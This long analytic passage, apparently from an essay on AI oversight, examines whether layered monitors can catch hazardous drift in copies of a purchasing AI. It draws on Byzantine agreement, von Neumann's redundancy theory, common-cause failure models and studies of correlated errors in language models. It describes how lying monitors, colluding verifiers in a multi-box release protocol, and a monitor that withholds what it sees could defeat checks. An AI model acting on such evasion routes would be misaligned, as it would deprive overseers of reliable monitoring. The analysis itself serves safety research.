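The smallest case has three monitors, X, Y and Z. X has inspected purchasing copy A and sends its verdict, "replace" or "keep", to the other two. Y controls A's access to the bank account and Z controls its access to suppliers. Y and Z can tell each other what they heard before they act. There are two requirements:

- If Y and Z are both sound, they must act on the same verdict.
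- If X is sound, any sound monitor must act on the verdict X sent.

Suppose Y hears "replace" from X, while Z claims that X told it "keep". Y knows that X or Z is lying, but not which. If Z is the liar, X is sound and Y must act on "replace". Y cannot rule this out, so it must act on "replace" whenever it receives these two messages. By the same reasoning, Z must act on "keep" whenever it hears "keep" from X and Y claims that X said "replace".

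Now suppose X is the liar. It tells Y "replace" and Z "keep", and Y and Z truthfully report to each other what they heard. Each receives exactly the messages described above, so Y closes the bank account while Z lets A go on ordering. Two sound monitors have acted on different verdicts, which breaks the first requirement. Pease and colleagues proved that even an unlimited exchange of messages would not help, because X can keep telling each of them a consistent story.

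A fourth monitor, W, solves the problem. X sends its verdict to W, Y and Z, each of them forwards what it received to the other two, and each acts on the majority of its three reports. If X is sound and Z lies, Y still has two correct reports, one from X and one from W. If X is the liar, the other three are sound and forward its messages accurately, so they all hold the same three reports and reach the same result. They only need to agree in advance on what to assume if a message is missing.

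The general bound follows from the three-monitor case. Suppose some procedure allowed six monitors to tolerate two liars. Three computers could then run it by each simulating two monitors. One faulty computer would produce at most two lying monitors, which the procedure tolerates, so three computers could tolerate one liar. The three-monitor case shows that this is impossible, so no such procedure exists. The same argument rules out 3*f* monitors tolerating *f* liars for any *f*, since each computer can simulate *f* monitors.

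The original procedure requires many more messages as the group grows. Four monitors exchange nine messages to settle one verdict. Seven monitors, enough for two liars, exchange 156, and ten monitors, enough for three, exchange 3,609. deVadoss and Artzt recommend a later method that requires far fewer messages. A leader proposes a decision, and the members act once 2*f* + 1 of them have confirmed it, which is three in a group of four. Any two sets of three from that group share at least two members, and at least one of those is sound, so the group cannot confirm two contradictory decisions.

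The result lowers the number of failures that the monitors in Dakara's proposal can tolerate. If 100 monitors count their own votes and exchange ordinary messages, they can tolerate at most 33 bad ones, rather than the 49 that a simple majority seems to allow. If 34 lie, no procedure can guarantee that the sound monitors will even agree on whether to make a repair.

### Signatures and trusted counters

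Signed messages raise the limit again. X attaches to its verdict a code that only X can produce and anyone can check, and Y and Z pass the signed verdicts on to each other. Z can no longer invent a "keep" that X never sent. If X signs two conflicting verdicts, Y and Z both have proof that X is faulty, and both follow the same agreed default. Three monitors can then tolerate one liar. Lamport and colleagues showed that with signatures, the sound members can agree on what a sender said no matter how many liars there are. But for a majority vote, the sound votes must also outnumber the bad ones. In a later note on the paper by Pease and colleagues, Lamport gives the requirement with signatures as 2*f* + 1, which allows for 49 bad monitors among 100.

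Signatures need some care when the monitors are copies, because each signing key has to be secret and copies that start from the same stored state share everything in it. The operator would have to issue a separate key to each copy after starting it and make sure that no copy could read another's.

A trusted vote counter has much the same effect. If every monitor reports once to a single counter, like the voting unit in Hewlett-Packard's servers, a lying monitor cannot tell different listeners different things. Dakara's figure of one half is then correct for the vote itself. The operator now has to trust the counter, which sits above the monitors. That may be worthwhile, because the counter doesn't need to learn anything, and engineers can check a short, fixed program far more thoroughly than an AI system. The counter also needs the power to carry out the repair, or the losing side could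 ignore the result.

Monitors can agree on false information. Lamport and colleagues point out that majority voting assumes that all sound processors give the same output, which requires them to have the same input. A faulty sensor can give processors different inputs even over one shared wire, if its signal is so weak that some read it as 0 and others as 1. Much of the monitors' input comes from A, the system under suspicion, which could show false accounts to one monitor and the real ones to another. The monitors can compare what they received, but they would find no discrepancy if A gave them all the same false accounts, so they need a log that A cannot edit.

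Sound monitors may also disagree, as the purchasing copies did over saline. Suppose 30 of 100 monitors have drifted and vote against every repair, and a repair needs 51 votes. If 20 of the 70 sound monitors do not notice the problem, the repair gets only 50 votes and fails. Dakara's claim that half the monitors must malfunction therefore assumes that every working monitor recognises every malfunction.

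### Isolated systems that verify one another

The Byzantine bound allows for liars that coordinate perfectly, whereas *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes a design to prevent any coordination. Several superintelligences, built to be very different from one another, each run in an isolated "box" and cannot talk to people or to each other. Each can submit a proof that it is aligned, ask permission to modify itself, or report a hidden message in another's submission. The others judge each submission without seeing one another's judgements. The protocol releases a system when several high-reputation systems have accepted its proof and its own reputation is high.

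The protocol looks for the largest group of systems that usually agree with each other, which Negozio calls the *consistent group*. It treats that group's majority view as the truth, so no person decides which judgements are correct. Systems gain reputation when they match the majority view and lose it when they don't. Negozio compares this to a professor whose students blame a flat tyre for a missed exam. The professor separates them and asks which tyre it was. Their answers will match if they are telling the truth, but will probably differ if they are lying.

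If two honest systems make mistakes independently, each at a rate *ε*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *ε*)² + *ε*². For a 10% error rate that is 82%. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only by chance, half the time. With ten systems, 200 submissions to judge and a threshold of 66% agreement, the proof's formula gives at least a 98.9% chance that the consistent group contains all the honest systems and no others. The theorem holds with as few as two honest systems, however many dishonest ones there are, whereas a majority vote fails once half the voters are dishonest.

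That advantage depends on the coin-toss assumption, which is hard to defend. A system that judged honestly on everything except one crucial proof would agree with the honest systems about 82% of the time and stay in the group. Dishonest systems that approved every submission would always agree with each other. If there were enough of them, they would form the largest group, and the honest systems would lose reputation for disagreeing. Negozio argues that liars would have no way to settle on one of the endless false definitions of alignment. But the protocol also assumes that all the systems want to be released, which could lead several of them to approve everything without communicating.

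Copies would fit the protocol especially badly because it requires the systems to be very different. It also denies them large memories that they can freely read and write, partly so that none can simulate another and predict its verdict. But a copy could predict another copy's verdict well from its own judgement, without simulating it. Negozio does not explain how to build the boxes or systems that are different enough, and acknowledges that running more boxes makes it more likely that at least one system will escape.

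In the basic version, a released system audits every later candidate, which creates a chain with that system at the top. Release also removes the system from the group whose members check one another, so the auditor has no monitor of its own. As an extra precaution, an operator could run several such groups in parallel and release nothing until a candidate from each had audited the others, so that one honest candidate could block a bad release.

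## The argument that layers of monitors make undetected drift rare

In theory, each extra monitor makes undetected drift much less likely. If B misses hazardous drift in A one time in 20, and C independently misses it one time in 20, both miss it one time in 400. Adding a fourth copy with the same independent miss rate lowers the chance to one in 8,000. The *recursive redundancy argument* is that, by the same reasoning, if each monitor rarely fails and monitors are monitored in turn, the operator can make the chance that all fail together as small as it likes. The argument depends on five premises.

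1. Each monitor rarely fails to notice hazardous drift in the system it checks.
2. Monitors fail independently, so a miss by one does not make a miss by another more likely.
3. Hazardous drift is detectable, meaning that a sound monitor could recognise it from what it is able to inspect.
4. Repair is faster than spread, so the operator can replace a drifted copy before it does serious harm or corrupts others.
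5. Nothing in the system works against the check.

If *n* monitors each miss drift with probability *q*, and their misses are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is *q*ⁿ. With *q* at 5%, five monitors all miss about one case in 3.2 million. Even ten poor monitors that each miss half of all cases would together miss only one in 1,024, so the result depends more on independence than on the quality of any one monitor.

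This calculation assumes that one objection is enough to flag a decision, which increases false alarms. If each of ten monitors independently objects to 2% of harmless decisions, about 18% of harmless decisions will draw at least one objection. Requiring a majority to object can reduce both misses and false alarms compared with using a single monitor.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

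In January 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann gave lectures published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He asked how a computer or a nervous system could give dependable results when any of its parts might misfire. In his model, a machine consists of simple switches, and each switch gives the wrong output with probability *ε* every time it operates.

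One of his examples shows what happens if nothing corrects the errors. A loop stores a single yes or no by repeatedly sending itself the same signal. If it makes an error with probability *ε* per cycle, the chance that it still holds the right answer after *s* cycles is ½ + ½(1 − 2*ε*)ˢ. With an error rate of 1% per cycle, that chance falls to about 57% after 100 cycles and approaches 50% in the long run. Gács (1986), in later work on reliable computation, concluded more generally that stored information decays and a machine must actively maintain it.

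Von Neumann's first remedy was to run three identical machines on the same input and take the majority answer. Suppose each is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two machines are wrong, which has probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*), or if all three are, which has probability *e*³. The sum is 3*e*² − 2*e*³, which for *e* = 0.01 is 0.000298, or about one in 3,400.

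An operator can apply the vote twice by splitting nine machines into three groups. Each group votes, and the three verdicts go to a final vote. If each machine is wrong once in a hundred times, each group has an error rate of 0.000298. Putting that rate back into the formula gives a final error rate of about 0.00000027, or one in 3.8 million.

A single vote among all nine copies would do about 20 times better still, because five of them would have to be wrong for it to fail. The layered version can fail with four wrong copies, if two are in one group and two in another. Layers are therefore a less efficient way to use nine copies, but they keep each vote small and let an operator correct errors at every stage of a long process before they accumulate.

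### Why fallible voters create a threshold

The figures above assume that whatever counts the votes never makes a mistake. Von Neumann dropped that assumption, since the counter is also a switch and can misfire like any other. If it reverses the verdict with probability *ε*, the final answer is wrong when the majority is wrong and the counter works, or when the majority is right and the counter fails. The new error rate is

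*e*′ = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*e*² − 2*e*³).

As long as the counter's error rate, *ε*, is below one half, the error rate after voting, *e*′, cannot be lower than *ε*, because every answer passes through the counter last. If the machines and the counter all err 1% of the time, voting raises the error rate slightly, to 1.03%.

Voting still stops errors from building up if the counters are reliable enough. Suppose the machines start out wrong 20% of the time and the counters are wrong 1% of the time. Over successive rounds of voting, the machines' error rate falls to 11%, 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.1%, then settles at about 1.03%. If the counters are wrong 20% of the time, voting makes the machines less accurate. Their error rate rises from 1% to 20%, 26%, 30% and 33%, and keeps approaching 50%.

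Voting can make the answer more reliable only if the counter errs less than one time in six. If each machine's error rate is ½ − *d*, then *d* is its advantage over a coin toss. A perfect count changes that advantage to 1.5*d* − 2*d*³, so voting multiplies it by at most 1.5. A counter with error rate *ε* then multiplies the result by 1 − 2*ε*. When *ε* is one sixth, this factor is two thirds, which cancels the most that voting could have gained. When *ε* is larger, each added layer shrinks the advantage and brings the answer closer to a coin toss.

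One in six is also the most favourable case, because it applies only when all three inputs should be the same. In a general machine, parts combine different signals and the errors add up. Von Neumann's construction for that case works only if *ε* is below 0.73%, though he noted that this figure has no absolute significance. It also roughly triples the number of parts for every step of the computation. He called the procedure impractical, since 160 steps would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts.

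In the hospital chain, the threshold matters only where a layer has to use judgement. A short program that counts the votes of three purchasing copies will almost never miscount, so its *ε* is close to zero. But if copy C has to decide whether B's objection to a saline order is reasonable, *ε* is the rate at which C misjudges such disputes, and nobody can assume it is below one in six.

### Bundles in place of a single answer

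Von Neumann got around the limit that the last part imposes by replacing every wire with a bundle of *N* wires carrying the same signal, so that no single faulty switch could spoil the answer. A bundle means yes if at least 93% of its wires are on and no if at most 7% are. Anything in between is a malfunction. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and recombines them, which pushes a bundle that is mostly on closer to fully on, and one that is mostly off closer to fully off.

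This arrangement also has a threshold. If each switch errs at least 1.07% of the time, larger bundles cannot bring the risk of malfunction below a fixed level. Below that error rate, reliability improves very steeply as the bundles grow. For switches that err 0.5% of the time, a later editor's recalculation gives a chance of malfunction per operation of about 3% with bundles of 1,000 wires, six in a million with 5,000, and three in ten billion with 10,000.

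Von Neumann applied this to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating 200,000 times a second. To average eight hours between errors, it would need bundles of 14,000 wires. Making the bundles 25% larger would make it about 1,600 times as reliable. The recursive redundancy argument relies on this effect, where a modest addition to an already large system makes failure much rarer.

A hospital could not use the method at every step, because some device must eventually turn the bundle into a single decision about whether to send a saline order. The system's error rate can't be lower than that device's.

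### What the proof assumes

Von Neumann assumed that every switch fails independently of the others and of the state of the machine. He said it would be much more realistic to let failures depend on each other, but used the simpler assumption. The benefit of a majority vote depends heavily on that independence. If three machines always err together, their majority is wrong as often as a single machine. If their errors always came in pairs, three machines with a 1% error rate each would return a wrong majority 1.5% of the time, and the operator would do better with one machine.

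Von Neumann also worried about feedback, because a machine whose signals return to the parts they came from can store its own errors and keep repeating them. His design shuffles wires at random to prevent this, but learning systems have no such shuffle. If A makes a poor decision and writes a note recommending it, the note makes the same decision more likely next time, and any copy that reads the note picks up the mistake.

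Von Neumann also did not think it realistic to give every part the same constant error rate. The rate might vary with the input, time or past events, but he did not do that more complicated calculation. Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of mathematical models of neurons, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because acceptable reliability required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

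The lectures don't address the premise that drift is detectable, because a switch's inputs determine its correct output, and any other output is clearly an error. Nobody has a table of correct outputs for an AI copy with four years of purchasing experience, so it can be unclear whether the copy has made an error.

### A monitoring pair in numbers

Suppose the hospital chain's two copies each have a 1% chance of drifting hazardously in a given month, and a sound copy misses drift in its partner 5% of the time. All five premises hold, except that a drifted copy is useless as a monitor. Undetected drift can then happen in three ways:

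- A drifts, B stays sound and B misses it: 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.000495.
- B drifts, A stays sound and A misses it: another 0.000495.
- Both drift in the same month: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

The total probability of undetected drift is 0.00109, or about 0.11% a month, which works out to one case in roughly 76 years. Without monitoring, at least one of the two copies would drift in 1.99% of months, or about once in four years, so mutual monitoring makes undetected drift about 18 times rarer. That may not be enough for a big operator, because a company that ran 1,000 such pairs would have about one undetected case every month.

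Another copy, C, could inspect both A and B. If C misses drift 5% of the time and never drifts itself because the operator keeps resetting it, the monthly chance of undetected drift falls to about 0.005%, or one case in about 1,700 years. A second inspector like C, also independent, would reduce that to one case in more than 33,000 years.

These numbers change considerably if one of the premises is only mostly true. Suppose no copy can recognise one hazardous drift in ten, perhaps because it looks like a reasonable lesson from experience. Such drift would appear in about 0.2% of months. That is more undetected drift than the estimate for the simple pair, and adding even a hundred monitors to the chain would not reduce it.

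The repair premise can fail even when every monitor works as promised. Suppose the chain runs many copies that read each other's notes. Each month, every drifted copy corrupts *k* others, and then the monitors find and repair 95% of all drifted copies. The number of drifted copies therefore changes by a factor of 0.05 × (1 + *k*) each month. If *k* is 10, the factor is 0.55 and the problem dies out. If *k* is 30, the factor is 1.55 and the drift spreads until few sound copies are left to corrupt. Monitoring more often would help, and so would letting copies read only notes that someone has checked.

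Slow drift is better for the operator because a sound monitor has more chances to notice it, perhaps several if the drift takes six months to become dangerous. But those chances are probably not independent, since a monitor that missed a pattern in March is likely to miss it in April for the same reason.

The 5% is the rate of honest mistakes, so the calculation doesn't cover a monitor that deliberately withholds what it sees. A partner with a reason to stay silent might notice every problem without reporting any, and it would do so in just the cases that matter.

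### Whether error correction extends from bits to goals

Supporters of *Substrate Needs Convergence* deny that results like von Neumann's apply to an AI's goals. The theory comes from Forrest Landry's reasoning, and Remmelt Ellen has spent years trying to explain it to AI safety researchers. Will Petillo summarized it in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* but declined to say whether he thought it was true. The theory is about machine ecosystems that can maintain themselves without people, so it doesn't cover a pair of copies that handle purchasing. But its objections to error correction would apply to any system that learns.

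#### What a monitor can recognise

Landry starts from the premise that any method of keeping an AI aligned must be a form of error correction. It takes in signals about what the system is doing, compares them with some reference and corrects the difference. Ellen argues that when error correction works at one level of a computer, that is little evidence it will work at the next. Redundant copies can repair a flipped bit in a file, but data garbled by a faulty cable needs a checksum, and a malicious program needs a virus scanner. None of these methods would reveal that a neural network has learned something harmful, and errors become harder to define at higher levels.

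This is a good objection to the premise that drift is detectable, and the sceptics also offer a stronger version. Landry appeals to a mathematical result that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given property, and infers that an AI could not establish that a learning system is aligned. The result resembles Rice's theorem, which rules out a perfect checker for all programs but allows one that is right about many programs and rejects any it cannot settle. Engineers can also write programs in a form that makes them easier to check. Landry further claims that no program could establish alignment even approximately, but this does not follow from the theorem.

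Carl Shulman had argued that self-reproducing space probes could keep their original instructions for an extremely long time. Digital storage allows redundant copies to be compared, so mutations should be many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. When Ellen objected that a learning system would change anyway, Shulman replied that she was overstating the role of error-correcting codes in his argument. The codes allow the same programs to remain available for eons and evaluate later changes. They do not protect against every change that learning could produce, although Shulman thought such changes might leave good properties intact for other reasons.

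Ellen saw a contradiction here, because a probe that can learn enough to start new civilisations will have code that no longer matches the original, which makes comparing the two useless. That is true of a bit-by-bit comparison, but Shulman's proposal doesn't need one. The hospital chain's reference copy can judge A's conduct without resembling A, just as a retired manager can judge a successor who works quite differently. Shulman's reply therefore shows that the standard can stay fixed, which supports the premise that monitors rarely fail, at least where failure comes from drift in the monitor itself. It doesn't show that a monitor using that standard will detect subtle drift in a system that knows much more than it does.

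#### Whether the task outgrows the monitors

A second objection is that monitoring gets harder as the system grows. Ellen argues that it takes several pieces of code to track everything one piece does, and that those pieces have effects of their own, which also need tracking. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of components. Ten components can form 45 pairs and 100 can form 4,950, and Ellen expects the real growth to be at least exponential. A monitor that is adequate today would then fail increasingly often as the system grew, contrary to the premise that each monitor rarely fails.

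Ellen also challenges the premise that repair is faster than spread. An inspection takes far longer than a single step of computation, and the code under inspection has to keep running in the meantime, so its effects may spread before the inspection ends.

The fifth of the nine steps in the summary is the claim that an AI needs more control than any system could have. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* supports this claim with an intuition rather than a proof. The pressure of a gas is easy to predict because the random movements of its molecules average out, but the paths of three bodies orbiting each other are hard to predict because a tiny error in the starting positions grows exponentially. If an AI's effects on the world are more like those orbits, even a very good model of them will soon be wrong. Several commenters, including Ellen, agreed that this step is the crux.

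The discussion also produced a formula, *y* = *x*ᵃ − *x*ᵇ. Here *x* is the AI's capability, *y* is its effect on the world, *a* is how fast control grows with capability, and *b* is how fast the things that need controlling grow. If *b* is larger than *a*, the effect is negative whenever *x* is above 1, and it gets worse as *x* rises. The formula clarifies the disagreement but can't settle it, because the dispute is about whether *b* is larger than *a*. The cut-off at 1 is also meaningless until someone specifies the unit of capability.

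The scale objection is weakest where it assumes that a monitor must follow every effect. B needs to notice when the hospitals are about to run out of saline, but it doesn't need to know everything that A's orders do to the medical supply market. The number of ways to cause serious harm may grow with capability, but nobody in the dispute has shown that it grows faster than the ability to notice them. The commenter Dakara pointed out that an aligned AI could stop improving itself, or make itself simpler, if it found it was becoming too complex to monitor. The reply was that someone else would then build an AI without such limits. That may be true, but it is an argument about competition and doesn't affect the monitors' failure rate.

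Tamsin Leake, who also debated Ellen, agreed that containing an AI as it becomes more intelligent is likely to be fraught. Leake proposed working on systems that keep steering towards good outcomes even when nothing contains them. In the monitoring pair, this would make drift itself less common. If each copy drifted in 0.1% of months instead of 1%, undetected drift would be about 11 times rarer with no improvement in monitoring. Another reply to Ellen proposed that a first aligned AI could design a second with enough error correction to remain uncorrupted until the end of the universe. Ellen's objection about levels applies fully to that proposal, since error-correcting codes protect the program but not what it learns.

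#### Selection among the failures that escape

One objection is that selection acts on whatever the monitors miss. Petillo compares it to cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that start to grow out of control, but the few that resist are the ones that go on to kill the patient. He leaves open whether an AI would do better than an immune system because it is intelligent, or worse because it is larger and more complex.

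Extra rounds of monitoring can catch far less drift than the first round's miss rate suggests if monitors tend to miss the same copies. Suppose 1,000 copies have drifted. In 900 of them the drift is easy to see, and a monitor misses it 5% of the time. In the other 100 it is hard to see, and a monitor misses it 90% of the time. The first round misses 135 copies, a miss rate of 13.5%. If three rounds were independent at that rate, two or three copies would escape detection. Instead, about 73 would, almost all of them with drift that is hard to see. The monitors are equally good in every round, but the miss rate rises from 13.5% in the first to 62% in the second and 88% in the third because more of the remaining copies have drift that is hard to see.

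The sceptics are in effect disputing that the monitors fail independently. Misses cluster on whatever the monitors are bad at detecting. This can happen without any copy intending it, but the result is rather like having something in the system that works against the check.

But filtering alone only leaves the copies that got through the checks. For selection to build on itself, those survivors have to pass on what let them survive. That would happen if the hospital chain used the notes of copies with long clean records as the starting point for new ones, which many managers would regard as good practice, but not if every new copy started from the same tested original. One participant in the debate pointed out that natural selection needs variation, and that coding schemes can make random variation in stored information as rare as anyone wants. This is true of the stored original and is a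 strong reason to return to it often, but it doesn't apply to what copies learn between resets.

#### How long the safeguard has to last

Dakara's main reply is that safety is needed only for a finite period, even if evolutionary pressure would eventually defeat any control system. An AI might spend 20 years giving humanity useful technology and then destroy itself. During those years, a harmful change would have to get past every layer at once. If one of 100 layers malfunctioned, the other 99 would report it and replace it, and the AI could build 10,000 layers if 100 seemed too few.

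The first part of this reply accepts all five premises but argues for a weaker conclusion. It is correct but incomplete. On the figures above, a monitoring pair has a 23% chance of at least one undetected case in 20 years. Adding one independent inspector that never drifts reduces this to 1.2%, and adding two reduces it to 0.06%. A commenter on Petillo's post suspected that the impossibility proofs depend on infinite time. The response was that they don't, and Landry speaks of a handful of human generations. But neither side has offered a way to calculate the rate, so nobody can say whether 20 years is short or long.

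The second part, that all the layers must fail together, only restates the assumption that the layers are independent. Dakara's point that evolution is slow would be a good answer if evolution had to break each layer separately. But a change that the first monitor can't detect may already be undetectable to the other 99, particularly if they are copies of it.

By this calculation, adding five of the inspectors described above to the original pair would keep the chance of any undetected drift below 0.4% for a million years. This suggests that the calculation is wrong, because nobody would trust seven copies of a purchasing system for that long. The figure is so low because the calculation treats the inspectors' 5% chances as independent, even though the inspectors all started from the same file.

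## Faults that copies share

In engineering, a *common-cause failure* occurs when several components fail at once from one shared cause. Two cooling pumps can fail together because they have the same design, because one crew serviced both incorrectly, or because they are in the same room and it floods. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy. They credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of these failures since 1975.

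The hospital chain's copies have more in common than two pumps do, because A and B started from the same weights and read much of the same material. A weakness in those weights might do no harm for years, until a trade newsletter prints the kind of argument that the system resists poorly. If A and B both read it that week, both may drift at once. An inspector that the operator resets every week has the same weakness, and may drift too if it has to read the newsletter to judge A's orders.

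### How a shared cause limits the benefit of more copies

The simplest way to allow for shared causes is the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a fraction *b* of each component's failures comes from causes that make every component fail at once, and that the rest are independent. If each copy drifts hazardously with probability *d* per month, all the copies drift together with probability *bd*, and each also drifts on its own with probability (1 − *b*)*d*.

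Take the monitoring pair from the earlier calculation, with 1% drift a month and 5% misses. If *b* is 10%, undetected drift can happen in these ways:

- Both copies drift from a shared cause: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
- One copy drifts on its own and the other misses it: 2 × 0.009 × 0.991 × 0.05 = 0.00089.
- Both drift in the same month for separate reasons: 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00008.

The total is about 0.2% a month, or one case in 42 years, compared with one in 76 years if all drift is independent. That is worse but not disastrous. Shared causes make a larger difference when the operator adds inspectors. If failures are independent, one inspector extends the interval to about 1,700 years and a second to more than 33,000. If the shared causes affect the inspectors too, the first extends it to about 80 years and the second to 83. A thousand more would leave it at 83, because the risk cannot fall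 below *bd*, which is 0.1% a month. To reach 1,700 years with any number of inspectors, the operator would need *b* to be below 0.5%.

Monitors can also miss the same cases. If five monitors each miss 5% of cases, and a tenth of those misses come from a shared blind spot, all five will miss about one case in 200, rather than the one in 3.2 million expected if their misses were independent.

The model is crude because it counts a cause as shared only if it makes every component fail. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that risk studies of commercial nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, which give separate probabilities to failures of two components, three components and so on. These would describe the hospital chain better, but the floor would remain as long as some causes can make every copy fail.

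An operator would find it very hard to show that *b* is small. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently when failures have to be extremely rare. The hospital chain has the same difficulty. To be 95% confident that *b* is below 0.5%, it would have to see copy A drift hazardously about 600 times without B once drifting from the same cause. At a drift rate of 1% a month, that would take one pair about 5,000 years. A company with 1,000 pairs could do it in five years, but all those hazardous drifts would still have to happen first.

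### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In *N-version programming*, several programmers or teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority of the programs' outputs. Supporters hoped that people who worked apart would make different mistakes. The best-known test of this independence is an experiment that Knight and Leveson reported in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

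Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results for each input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

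The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed. A California program failed on all 323 inputs where one Virginia program failed. The published counts imply that when one program failed, another picked at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time. In the beta-factor model, that corresponds to a *b* of roughly 2% for a pair of programs by different people.

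About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. Others covered only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They also suggested that compilers and tests tend to catch one-off slips but miss shared misunderstandings. If so, better testing could raise *b* even as it reduces total failures.

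#### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that the acceptance tests were inadequate and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They said a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and their own experiment had found very few identical ones.

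In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, published around 1990, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA team had counted identical faults and had not tested whether failures were independent. A vote goes wrong when most programs fail on the same input, whatever the reason, and in the 1986 data faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs often made both fail on the same input. A group led by NASA had since tested 20 more programs, written by a method closely related to UCLA's, and had also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent. Knight and Leveson doubted that more testing would solve the problem, because whoever designs the tests is likely to overlook the same cases as the programmers.

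The reply is convincing on independence, particularly because of the NASA result. The criticism about scale is stronger, because these were small programs written by students, and the 1986 paper says that its result might not extend to other applications. The paper also doesn't claim that voting is useless. Single programs failed 0.07% of the time on average, while groups of three that voted failed 0.004% of the time, or about 17 times less often. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the groups would have failed about 0.0001% of the time, so their actual failure rate was nearly 40 times what the theory predicted.

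#### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents. Each of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language had one attempt, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

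Many of the failures occurred because the specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, and many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

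Majority voting in groups of three still reduced the average from 387 failures per million to 131. More than half of the original average came from a single program that failed 10,469 times, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program. The worst group of three failed 419 times. In each of the three languages, programs also failed together on 419 inputs, so the group's failures probably came from the shared geometric fault, which a majority vote cannot remove when most of the voters have it. The result resembles the beta-factor model, in which redundancy quickly removes individual faults but leaves shared ones.

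### Language models that make the same mistakes

Two good models will often agree because both are right. To measure shared faults instead, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. Across 349 models on a second set, where most questions had ten choices, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that monitors may become more alike as they improve.

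Later studies found similar patterns in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models forecasting 568 questions, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Adding a person to a group of AI monitors may therefore help more than adding another AI, at least on questions that people can judge as well as the models can.

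#### Two checkers that accept the same false claim

A monitor usually has to accept or reject something, which is closer to the task in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had pairs of models judge the same claims, and measured how often both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim with probability

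*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the rate at which both monitors would miss the same case if their errors were independent, and the rest is the extra overlap. If two monitors each miss 5% of hazardous drift and their errors are uncorrelated, both miss the same case 0.25% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, which is in the range the study measured, this rises to about 1.7%. When one monitor misses a drift, the other then has about a one-in-three chance of missing it too, instead of one in twenty. In the hospital chain, the first inspector would extend the interval between undetected cases to about 250 years instead of 1,700, even if no two copies ever drifted from a shared cause.

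The researchers also tried reading the models' internal activity with simple classifiers instead of relying on the models' answers. The share of false claims that the models jointly accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the classifiers were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

#### Larger panels

A panel of monitors whose errors are correlated is a weaker check than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. By a standard formula, *k* judges are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes, where *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The correlation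 was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity was fairly strong evidence but far from proof. Item difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. However, some of these sentences have no clear answer, so a model that disagrees with most of 100 people is not always wrong in the way that a monitor is when it overlooks a dangerous order.

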